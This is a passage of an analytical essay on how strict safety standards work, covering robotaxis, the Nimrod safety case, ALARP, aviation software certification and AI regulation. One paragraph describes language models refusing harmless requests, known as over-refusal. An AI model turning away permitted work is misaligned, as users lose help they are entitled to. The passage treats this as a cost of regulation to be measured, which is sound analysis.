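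Employees deciding whether to tell their managers about a problem face a similar choice. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has worked on several major accident investigations, discussed such problems in testimony about offshore drilling, which the MIT Energy Initiative published as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. In a surprisingly large number of accidents, she said, someone had detected unsafe conditions beforehand, but the organisation had not adequately reported or investigated them. Some managements make sure they hear only good news. Leveson also called it futile to fire operators for mistakes that arise from a system's design.

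This supports the claim that fear and indifference suppress bad news, but it does not show that high standards do. The managers Leveson criticised assumed that accidents were inevitable, which is close to the opposite of demanding near-perfection. Cruise, a robotaxi company that California fined after finding it had not been fully truthful about a 2023 crash, is more relevant, but it is only one case. The inequality also suggests that regulators can discourage concealment without lowering the standard. They can make discovery more likely, punish concealment more heavily or reduce the penalty for companies that report their own faults.

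### When only one kind of error has a price

A robotaxi that reaches a junction with dead traffic lights can go ahead or stop and ask for help. If going ahead has a probability *p* of causing a crash, a crash costs *H* and a needless stop costs *W*, then stopping is better when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*).

If a crash does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, a self-driving car should stop when the chance of a crash is above about 1 in 10,000. But the company may bear all the harm from a crash and only a hundredth of the harm from a stop, because other road users bear the rest. The company then minimizes its own losses by having the car stop whenever the chance is above about 1 in a million. Between those two probabilities, the car stops even though going ahead would be better for everyone else. A near-perfection standard encourages this if it is based on crashes and leaves out obstruction.

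Economists have argued since the 1970s that demanding near-perfect safety distorts drug regulation. Journalists can find patients harmed by a bad drug but can seldom identify those who died waiting for a good one, so officials have more reason to fear approving a drug than delaying it. A language model can likewise avoid harmful answers by refusing requests so broadly that it also rejects harmless ones, which is known as over-refusal, and journalists rarely report on the users it turns away.

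Slotkin describes a fire at a San Francisco substation that cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treated dead traffic lights as four-way stops, as their designers intended, and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before going on. Requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing, several at the same junctions, while human drivers honked and went around them. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions during the power cut, and none of them crashed.

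Slotkin presents the stopped Waymo cars as a safety success that looked like a failure. Zipper counts the stops among the mistakes that human drivers would not make, since the cars jammed major junctions across the city. A blocked junction can also hold up an ambulance or a fire engine, so stopping isn't always the safe choice. It is unclear whether a demand for near-perfection caused the problem. It is reasonable for one car to request help at a dark junction, but the trouble came from many cars requesting it at once, and stricter testing might have found that fleet-wide weakness. The stops also drew scrutiny. A city supervisor called for a hearing, and Waymo changed its software and procedures.

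Overcaution is therefore more likely when its downsides are hard to see, as with a refused question or a delayed drug. Regulators can correct for this by measuring needless stops and refusals along with accidents. They may still want a machine to stop at very low probabilities of harm if the harm would be permanent, because *H* is then enormous.

### Paper safety

No inspector can watch a system long enough to see whether it fails once in a billion hours, so inspectors mostly judge documents. A manager with a fixed budget can pay an engineer to search for new hazards or a consultant to write up the known ones. The write-up helps the system pass review, while discovering a new hazard may delay approval. Critics say that stricter targets therefore shift more work from finding new hazards to documenting known ones.

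The best-documented safety case that became a formality is the one for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in Nimrod XV230 over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's findings as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

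Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, explained how the Nimrod safety case had gone wrong. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced all of it to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed. Officials approved it during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the hazards in it were still open or lacked proper safeguards, including the one that destroyed XV230. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel could meet pipes at 400 degrees.

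Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Trivial hazards received as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process instead of whether the aircraft was safe. Consultants wrote at great length to justify their invoices and to give the reports what Haddon-Cave called a "thud factor". He considered the resulting "paper safety" dangerous in itself because it gave people false confidence. A public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases.

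The Nimrod case shows that an organisation can meet a demand for evidence without making anything safer, but not that the demand was too strict. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces a passage in which Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He also concludes that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them, but he wanted them shorter, written by the armed forces with their own crews and maintainers, and renamed "risk cases". The Military Aviation Authority, Britain's military aviation regulator, kept the old name, and its safety-case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod as an example in a chapter on common pitfalls.

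#### Leveson's criticism

Leveson objects to safety cases as a method. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, many people proposed that American regulators adopt them, and Leveson wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) in response. Leveson (2014) summarised the argument in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion named after a newspaper article. The main problem is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is, and reviewers have the same bias.

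Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge whatever argument a company chooses. Leveson recalled a European regulator who said systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand, so they accepted probability calculations showing that the systems would meet their targets. Leveson asked how they could know the calculations were right if they did not understand the designs, and the regulator had no answer. This is the closest Leveson's criticism comes to an argument against near-perfection, because a target of one failure in a billion hours depends on such calculations.

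Reviewing safety cases properly also takes many people. Norway had about 100 highly trained specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the US had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or one for every 58. Leveson feared that the work would overwhelm American regulators. She added that some companies promoting safety cases in the US hoped to escape existing rules by writing their own arguments instead. A related worry applies to OpenAI's safety cases, which the company writes itself.

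Leveson's alternative is still strict. Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator specifies the procedures and features that a system must have. Leveson pointed out that civil aviation, which has one of the best accident records, relies on such rules, as does SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Before SUBSAFE began in 1963, the navy lost a submarine every two or three years on average. In the 48 years between then and Leveson's oil testimony, it lost none that the programme had certified, although the uncertified USS Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 men on board.

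Differences in accident rates between industries are weak evidence for either method. Leveson's 2011 paper said that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates, but Peter Wilkinson of the consultancy Noetic Group questioned this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. In the mailing-list discussion, Leveson warned against attributing a country's accident rate to its type of regulation, since industries and cultures differ so much. *Safety Cases* (2020), by researchers in the field, concedes that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. It finds some of Leveson's criticisms credible and others based on false premises. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts the point about bias and says that a good safety case must also examine why a system may be unsafe.

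Prescriptive rules can misdirect effort too. *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1986) examined the US workplace safety agency, which issued more than 4,000 general standards soon after it opened. The standards covered details such as the spacing of handrail brackets, yet their machine-guarding specifications applied to only 15% of machines. Over half of deaths in oil and gas drilling came from poor operating procedures and only a sixth from equipment and facilities, but the agency's proposed drilling rules consisted mainly of technical requirements. Its limit on arsenic cost almost $70 million for each life it was expected to save. Viscusi blamed a policy of making rules as strict as industry could afford, without weighing costs against benefits.

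### How a stricter rule can lower average safety

Viscusi had earlier written *Optimal Standards with Incomplete Enforcement* (1979) with another economist, Richard Zeckhauser. In their analysis, a firm decides whether to comply by comparing the cost of meeting a standard with the expected penalty for ignoring it, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. When the regulator tightens the standard, firms that still comply become safer, but others stop complying. Viscusi and Zeckhauser concluded that a regulator without the resources to enforce a rule fully should usually set a looser one than it would if every firm obeyed.

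An invented example shows how raising a standard can lower average safety. Suppose that meeting a standard *s* costs a firm *k* × *s*², where *k* is lower for more efficient firms and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Firms that comply deliver safety *s*, and firms that don't deliver none. The expected penalty for breaking the rule is 0.5, so a firm complies if *ks*² is at most 0.5. At *s* = 0.7, compliance costs even the least efficient firm only 0.49, so every firm complies and average safety is 0.7. At *s* = 1, only firms with *k* up to 0.5 comply, and the average falls to 0.5. At *s* = 2, only one firm in eight complies, and the average is 0.25. Average safety is highest at a standard of about 0.71, and above that it equals 0.5/*s*.

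The result depends heavily on the assumption that non-compliant firms deliver no safety, but real firms also worry about customers, insurers and lawsuits. If non-compliant firms kept a safety level of 0.5, the averages at the three standards would be 0.70, 0.75 and 0.69, and almost all of the fall would disappear. The result also depends on the cost curve. If the cost were *k* × *s* instead of *k* × *s*², tightening the standard from 1 to 2 would leave the average at 0.5.

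The penalty in the example is also fixed, so a firm that narrowly misses the standard pays as much as one that makes no effort. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that the advice to set a looser standard depends on the shape of the penalty, and found that US regulators used many penalties that vary. Suppose the expected penalty is instead half of the shortfall, so a firm delivering safety *q* pays 0.5 × (*s* − *q*). Each firm then improves until a little more safety would cost more than it saves in penalties, at *q* = 0.25/*k* or at the standard, whichever is lower. Under this penalty, a tighter standard raises average safety.

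| Standard *s* | Share complying under the fixed penalty | Average safety, fixed penalty | Average safety, penalty proportional to shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | all | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 1 | one half | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | one eighth | 0.25 | 0.77 |

At the lowest standard, the fixed penalty works better because it makes every firm comply fully. Public reactions to AI failures may resemble a fixed penalty if people are as angry with a company that narrowly misses near-perfection as with a careless one.

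Better enforcement removes the problem. At *s* = 2 the least efficient firm would have to spend 4 to comply, so an expected penalty of at least 4 would make every firm comply and raise average safety to 2. The regulator could reach that penalty with larger fines or more inspections. In a related model by Garvie and Keeler (1994), the regulator chooses how to monitor firms and how much to spend on enforcement, whereas earlier models had mostly taken penalties as given.

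Banning firms that don't comply also prevents average safety from falling, provided the regulator can identify them, because every product on sale then meets the standard. If a firm's business is worth 2 to its owners, half the firms will comply at *s* = 2 and the rest will close. Whether the public is safer depends on what replaces the closed firms' products. If people go back to something more dangerous, such as driving themselves, the ban does the same harm as waiting.

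Governments may also hesitate to enforce a ban that would close a large industry. The Clean Air Act's fine was nearly a ban, since it exceeded the price of most new cars in 1970, and Congress and the EPA postponed the limits. Companies that expect similar leniency will treat the penalty as smaller than it looks.

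## The case for standards that vary with the stakes

Supporters and critics of near-perfection mostly argue about a single limit on failure rates for every machine. A third view is that regulators should be equally strict with all developers about honesty and evidence, but that the failure rate they tolerate should depend on how much harm a failure would do and what the system replaces. A program that recommends films can be wrong every day, but one that sets insulin doses can't. A diagnostic system that makes more mistakes than a specialist may still do good in a town with no doctor.

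Looser standards for low-stakes uses only work if developers are honest about failures. A regulator who tolerates one failure in 10,000 uses has to know that the real rate isn't one in 100, and usually learns the rate from the developer. Regulators can encourage honesty by treating self-reported faults leniently, much as aviation authorities do with pilots who report their own mistakes.

### As low as reasonably practicable

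The British version dates from 1949, when the Court of Appeal ruled on the death of a miner in an underground roadway. Employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes the court's test. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, turns this into a formula. A company may leave the measure out if

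cost / benefit > *D*,

where *D* is the "disproportion factor". In ordinary cost-benefit analysis *D* is 1, and *ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to reconcile the two approaches. HSE has no formula for *D*, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance. As a rule of thumb, HSE's nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

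Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a leak that would kill ten neighbours, and an automatic shut-off system would cut that chance by 90%. The system would prevent 0.0009 deaths a year on average. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000, including £1,694,000 in human costs. Preventing these deaths is therefore worth about £2,040 a year, or £35,000 over 20 years at HSE's effective discount rate of 1.5% for safety benefits. A system that cost more than £35,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the company must pay up to £70,000 if *D* is 2, and up to £350,000 if *D* is 10.

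HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that companies must subtract their own savings from the cost. A £400,000 system that saved £60,000 in repairs would count as £340,000, so at a factor of 10 the plant would have to install it. A measure that was once too expensive can also become compulsory when its price falls.

Nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance directly, and if the true chance were 1 in 1,000, every threshold in the example would be ten times higher. HSE therefore expects companies to test how their answer changes with their assumptions, particularly if they want to show that a measure isn't worth its cost. A company can't rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone, or use one to justify doing less than established good practice.

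*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows how an unrealistic failure rate can mislead engineers who are trying to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In a simple system, software and a mechanical part back each other up, while another part works alone. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 1 in 100 and the lone part 1 in 100,000. Engineers sometimes give the software an implausibly low failure rate, such as 1 in 10<sup>31</sup>, which makes the lone part look like the main danger. If they can justify only 1 in 100 for the software, it and its backup would fail together about once in 10,000, assuming independence. That is ten times as often as the lone part fails, so the engineers should first improve the software and its backup.

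### The safety continuum

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) varies its demands by type of aircraft. Its *Mosaic NPRM* (2023), a proposal on light-sport aircraft, says the FAA bases the rigour of certification on a "safety continuum" that assesses how much risk each aircraft and its use create for the public. Under rules from 2004, the maker of a two-seat aircraft weighing less than 1,320 pounds could declare that the aircraft met an industry standard instead of obtaining the design certification that an airliner needs.

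The continuum also applies to failure rates. FAA guidance has allowed a catastrophic failure condition once in a million flight hours in the simplest single-engine aeroplanes, a thousand times as often as in an airliner. A 200-seat airliner carries about 100 times as many people as a two-seater, which accounts for only part of that difference. The remaining factor of ten reflects other judgements, including that private pilots choose the risk and that costly rules can keep useful safety equipment out of small aircraft.

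Regulators also vary the limit within a single aircraft. According to the aviation magazine Vertical, European rules for new electric aircraft allow a minor failure once in a thousand hours, but a catastrophic one only once in a billion if the aircraft carries passengers over congested areas. The billion-hour figure was originally based on existing accident rates. In the 1970s aircraft had about four accidents per million hours, and engineers attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. To improve on that, regulators set a target of less than one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that a large aircraft had 100 failure conditions that could kill, so they divided the target by 100.

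Regulators do not agree on how to measure the stakes. The Air Current reports that the FAA's continuum for powered-lift aircraft, which include many planned air taxis, has four levels that depend only on passenger seats and weight. An earlier draft also divided them by type of use. The FAA's approach is simpler to apply, but it treats a small air taxi over a city like a private aircraft of the same size over farmland.

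The continuum differs from the third position in that the FAA relaxes its requirements for small aircraft on evidence as well as on failure rate. Extensive tests and paperwork can cost more than a small aircraft is worth. A version that was equally strict about evidence for everyone would have to require equally honest evidence rather than equal amounts of it.

### The careful and competent driver

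British law sets the safety standard for automated vehicles by comparing them with the human drivers they replace. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer with them than without. Ministers can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament approve the principles. The Act defines driving "safely" only as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard", so the principles have to supply most of the detail. The Act is much more specific about honesty, making it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information about safety.

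The draft principles, published in June in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), set a standard of safety "equivalent" to that of careful and competent drivers, the lowest the Act permits. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that asking for one would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. It also said that expecting no collisions at all was unrealistic.

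The ten draft principles mostly describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. They include no numerical target, because Britain has too few automated vehicles to show whether a target is being met and collision data becomes available only after a vehicle is on the road. Under one principle, the vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which partly addresses Koopman's objection to averages. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* similarly adds legal and ethical questions to the comparison of total harm. Under another principle, comparisons with humans should use data representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

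The department also commissioned six public workshops on the standard. Participants supported it moderately, and more strongly when they understood that careful and competent drivers are safer than average ones. They often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous, and described good driving by how a person behaves rather than by crash rates.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). In Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025), a minister said the Act was on track to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027. Since May 2026 a separate scheme has offered permits for automated passenger services. The University of Warwick's *Expert comment automated vehicles permits for automated passenger services regulations 2026* describes the permits as short at first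 and longer as confidence grows. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reports that a motor trade body wants the principles to cover the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. A bad repair could make a car dangerous even if it drove well when ministers authorised it.

#### The United Nations rule

A United Nations forum adopted a similar standard on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Automated vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, write a safety case and monitor their vehicles in service. Japan's representative said the rules rely more on these duties than on pass/fail tests, according to a session record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs'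 *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

The regulation is not yet in force, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that they had six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying treaty object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

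The UN rule is close to the third position, with detailed duties on evidence and a benchmark based on what the vehicle replaces, but the benchmark is its weak point. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance that would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the phrase "competent and careful" (listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). One company might compare its car with a mathematical model of a driver and another with a list of good behaviours, so two cars could satisfy the same rule without being equally safe. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the regulations a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

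### Which way the standard moves

People who want stricter rules fear that an adjustable standard will gradually weaken. A company that wants a looser one can dispute how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do or how well humans perform, and it usually has more data than the regulator. Under ALARP, the company can also dispute the disproportion factor, because nobody has fixed its value.

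Britain's draft principles give this fear some support. The Act allowed a standard higher than that of careful and competent drivers. Several respondents to the government's call for evidence thought matching such drivers was too low a standard, while industry respondents said a higher one was neither realistic nor measurable. The government chose the lower standard. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) accuses politicians of a "love affair" with technology companies. But Wolmar is a long-time sceptic of driverless cars and doesn't show that lobbying changed the standard, which also matches the UN rule. A lower standard may not help the industry either, since research by the consultancy DG Cities found that a higher one could significantly increase public support. Fixed limits can also slip, as they did when US carmakers missed deadlines in the 1970s, but a legislature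 has to postpone them openly.

Critics of strict rules worry, conversely, that regulators will promise to judge a vehicle by its overall record and then react to a single crash. About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year. If automated vehicles made up a tenth of traffic and had half the current death rate, they would still be involved in about 80 deaths a year, more than one a week. A regulator who suspended them after each death would in effect be demanding near-perfection.

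The public may push regulators to treat a single crash as proof of failure. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo car collided with a motorbike in south London, and O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style…*, says many people took it as conclusive proof that the technology was dangerous. Their reaction doesn't show what a regulator would do, but the Department for Transport says its principles could help ministers judge an individual collision and decide on sanctions. This is reasonable if ministers ask whether the car drove as a careful person would have, but it becomes a problem if they treat the crash itself as proof of bad driving. They could reduce that risk by publishing, before any crash, what evidence would lead them to suspend a fleet.

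### Models without a fixed use

The third position assumes that someone knows what a system is for. A general-purpose AI model may help one person with homework and another with a drug dose, and its developer can't list every use in advance. It is also unclear what the model replaces. For a medical question that might be a doctor, a web search or no advice at all.

One approach is to regulate each use, so that a hospital needs strong evidence before it relies on the model and a games company needs little. This suits products with a clear purpose but not a public chatbot, which has to judge the stakes of each request itself. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million high-stakes questions a day. It makes one dangerous error per million when it recognises the stakes, and one per thousand when it doesn't. If it recognises 99% of these questions, it makes about 11 dangerous errors a day, and ten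 of them come from the 1% it missed. Making its answers to the recognised questions more reliable would prevent at most about one error a day. People who want to misuse a model also have a reason to disguise what they are asking.

Another answer is to set the standard by the worst harm a model could do. Under OpenAI's capability thresholds, a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks needs stronger safeguards even if most customers use it to write emails. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines both approaches. It sets stricter rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, and places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is easy to count but is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

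For the worst harms, a calculation like ALARP's gives little guidance because risk estimates differ so much. Russell's limit on the risk of losing control of AI allows an average of 80 deaths a year, equivalent to about £180 million at the value HSE places on preventing a death. At a one-in-ten risk, the equivalent would be £1.8 quadrillion a year, roughly twenty times the world's annual output. Someone who accepts the higher estimate would demand near-perfection whatever the cost, while someone who accepts the lower one might find today's spending adequate.

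Regulators can also limit what people do with a system, as the FAA does when it restricts the use of lightly certified aircraft. A company that runs a model on its own servers can similarly block some uses and watch for others. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can run a copy without those limits, so the safety case has to cover uses the company can no longer prevent.

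## Whether extreme reliability can be proved before a system is used

A limit on failures is only useful if someone can tell whether a system meets it. Engineers can check a limit of one failure per thousand uses by running the system a few thousand times and counting the failures, but they can't check a limit of one failure in a billion hours this way. Airliners still seem to come close to that limit, which makes aviation the obvious model for anyone who wants near-perfect AI. Whether AI developers could do the same depends on how the aircraft industry did it.

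### Where one in a billion comes from

As described earlier, regulators took the tenth of accidents that they attributed to aircraft systems and divided it among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions. According to the history in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the method goes back to the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s, when British regulators found it impractical to add up the probability of every hazard. They started from about one severe accident per million flight hours, a lower rate than the 1970s one given earlier, and reached the same limit:

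10<sup>−6</sup> × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour.

If an airliner had 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause three catastrophes per 10 million hours, three times what the regulators intended. The FAA says the numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and it accepts calculations that miss the limit by a factor of up to three. But it doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks the failure is, and a good calculation doesn't help if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The best-known near-perfection standard is therefore a planning figure that engineers use alongside design rules and their own judgement.

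For a fleet, the limit is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. They considered the limit reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems, but they objected that nobody could show that software met it.

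### Levels of rigour for software

Engineers can measure how often a pump or a circuit breaks and combine the rates, as in the example of the two obstacle detectors. Software doesn't wear out, but its faults are present from the first day, and a program fails whenever it meets the conditions that trigger one. Those conditions arise more or less at random, so a program has a failure rate, but engineers can't calculate it from the failure rates of its parts.

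The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can list all the states such a system could be in. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", which means planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The worse the possible consequences, the more rigorous this work has to be.

The industry's software standard, DO-178, sets no numerical limit on the errors that remain after checking. Its writers looked for a way to estimate them, but decided that no available method gave results they could trust. Instead, the standard has levels, ranging from Level A, which software must meet if it could cause a catastrophe, to Level E, for software with no effect on safety. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), Rushby counted the objectives in DO-178B, the version then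 in use.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Corresponding failure rate per hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | minor | 1 in 1,000 | 28 |

One objective requires developers to trace the code back to written requirements. Another requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, such as the two conditions for an alarm that should sound when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up.

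Level A has only one more objective than Level B, although the corresponding failure rate is a hundred times lower. Level A also requires more independent checking, but that doesn't explain the hundredfold difference. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, calls the missing link between the objectives and the failure rates a "conundrum". In Rushby's view, the standard seems to work fairly well, but nobody knows exactly how well, or which objectives are responsible.

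### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e<sup>−*λn*</sup>, which is 5% when *λ* = 3/*n*. After *n* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below

3/*n*.

To demonstrate a given rate they need about three times as many failure-free hours, miles or uses as the rate allows per failure.

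| Claim | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| No more than one failure per 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses |
| As safe as the average US driver (one death per 80 million miles) | 240 million miles |
| Five times as safe as the average US driver | 1.2 billion miles |
| No more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |
| Russell's limit for losing control of AI (one in 100 million a year) | 300 million years |

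A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,500 hours a year, would need almost 860 years to fly 3 billion hours. Over a 30-year service life, it would fly about 100 million hours. Flying that long without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below three per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the limit, so an aircraft type that met the standard could retire before its flight record proved it.

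Correcting faults as they are found doesn't shorten testing enough to make it practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli looked at data from an experiment in which programmers repeatedly tested and corrected a program. After one correction it failed on 98% of inputs, and after six it failed on fewer than one in a thousand. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough to control an aircraft after 23 corrections, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault, because each remaining fault causes failures less often than the one before it.

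Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. As the total time it had run in testing grew almost twelvefold, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

#### Cars

Cars are easier to test than airliners because their failures are more common. A fleet that drove 270 million miles without a death would show a rate below about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly better than the US average of 1.25. That distance is more than the 220 million miles that Slotkin reported for Waymo. If there were a single death, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7 and the upper bound would rise to about 1.8, above the US average.

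Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND did the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they matched that rate. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before releasing their cars.

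By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, the cars would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that they match the human rate. This is why the evidence on robotaxis is much better for injuries than for deaths. Commercial fleets are also far larger than the one Kalra and Paddock imagined, so a company can hope to show human parity on deaths within a few years, though it still could not show that its cars meet a limit of one death per billion hours. But it collects most of those miles by carrying passengers, so the cars are already in use before it has the proof.

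#### Starting with more confidence

A long test is less necessary if engineers already have good reason to trust a system. Littlewood and Strigini examined this using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a program which has run *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing will run another *t* hours is

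*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight without failure, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. An observer who wants a 1,000-hour test to show a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours must practically believe, before the test begins, that the program can run that long.

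Such a belief could come from the developer's record, but records are short. If a company's methods have produced an ultra-reliable system in all 20 of its projects, and nothing else is known, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives a 1 in 22 chance that the next system will not be ultra-reliable. They also considered mathematical proof, which engineers can use to show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification describes the real world correctly. In their view, combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

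### Writing the software three times

Engineers make hardware more reliable by adding spare parts. The software equivalent is to have separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, then use the output that most of them produce. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once.

If three versions fail independently, each with probability *p*, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3*p*². If each version fails once in a million runs, the system fails about three times in a trillion, or roughly once in 90 million hours at one run per second. Testers could establish the one-in-a-million rate with 3 million clean runs of each version, which takes 35 days. A few weeks of testing would then replace thousands of years of it, provided the versions do fail independently.

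Butler and Finelli pointed out that the whole saving comes from assuming that the versions fail independently. If they tend to fail together, the same system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would produce, which suggests that versions do tend to fail together. Other researchers confirmed this. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately still make mistakes on the same ones. Using separate versions does improve reliability, but by much less than the multiplication implies.

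Measuring how often the versions actually fail together is as hard as testing the whole system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, the system would fail about three times in 10 billion hours. If it instead fails once in 10 million hours, testers could watch it for 100 years and probably see no failures. They would conclude that the versions were independent and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

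Developers who use one AI model to check another face a similar difficulty, because two models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes. A test in which they rarely give the same wrong answer is weak evidence about mistakes that neither the testers nor the models have come across.

### Why airliners are reliable anyway

Airliners have nonetheless become extremely reliable. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) tries to explain how regulators' predictions can be right when their methods shouldn't work. Tests never reproduce real conditions perfectly, and over a billion hours even small differences matter. For example, engineers check that an engine can survive a bird strike by firing dead birds into it from a cannon, but experts still dispute how many birds to use, of what kind and at what speed.

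Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues that knowledge of a new airliner's reliability comes mainly from the record of earlier models, rather than from the tests and calculations. A new airliner closely resembles its predecessors, which have flown for millions of hours, so regulators can look at how often the old ones failed and check that the changes won't make the new one less reliable. Manufacturers deliberately preserve this resemblance. They waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting either into airliners, although both would have saved fuel.

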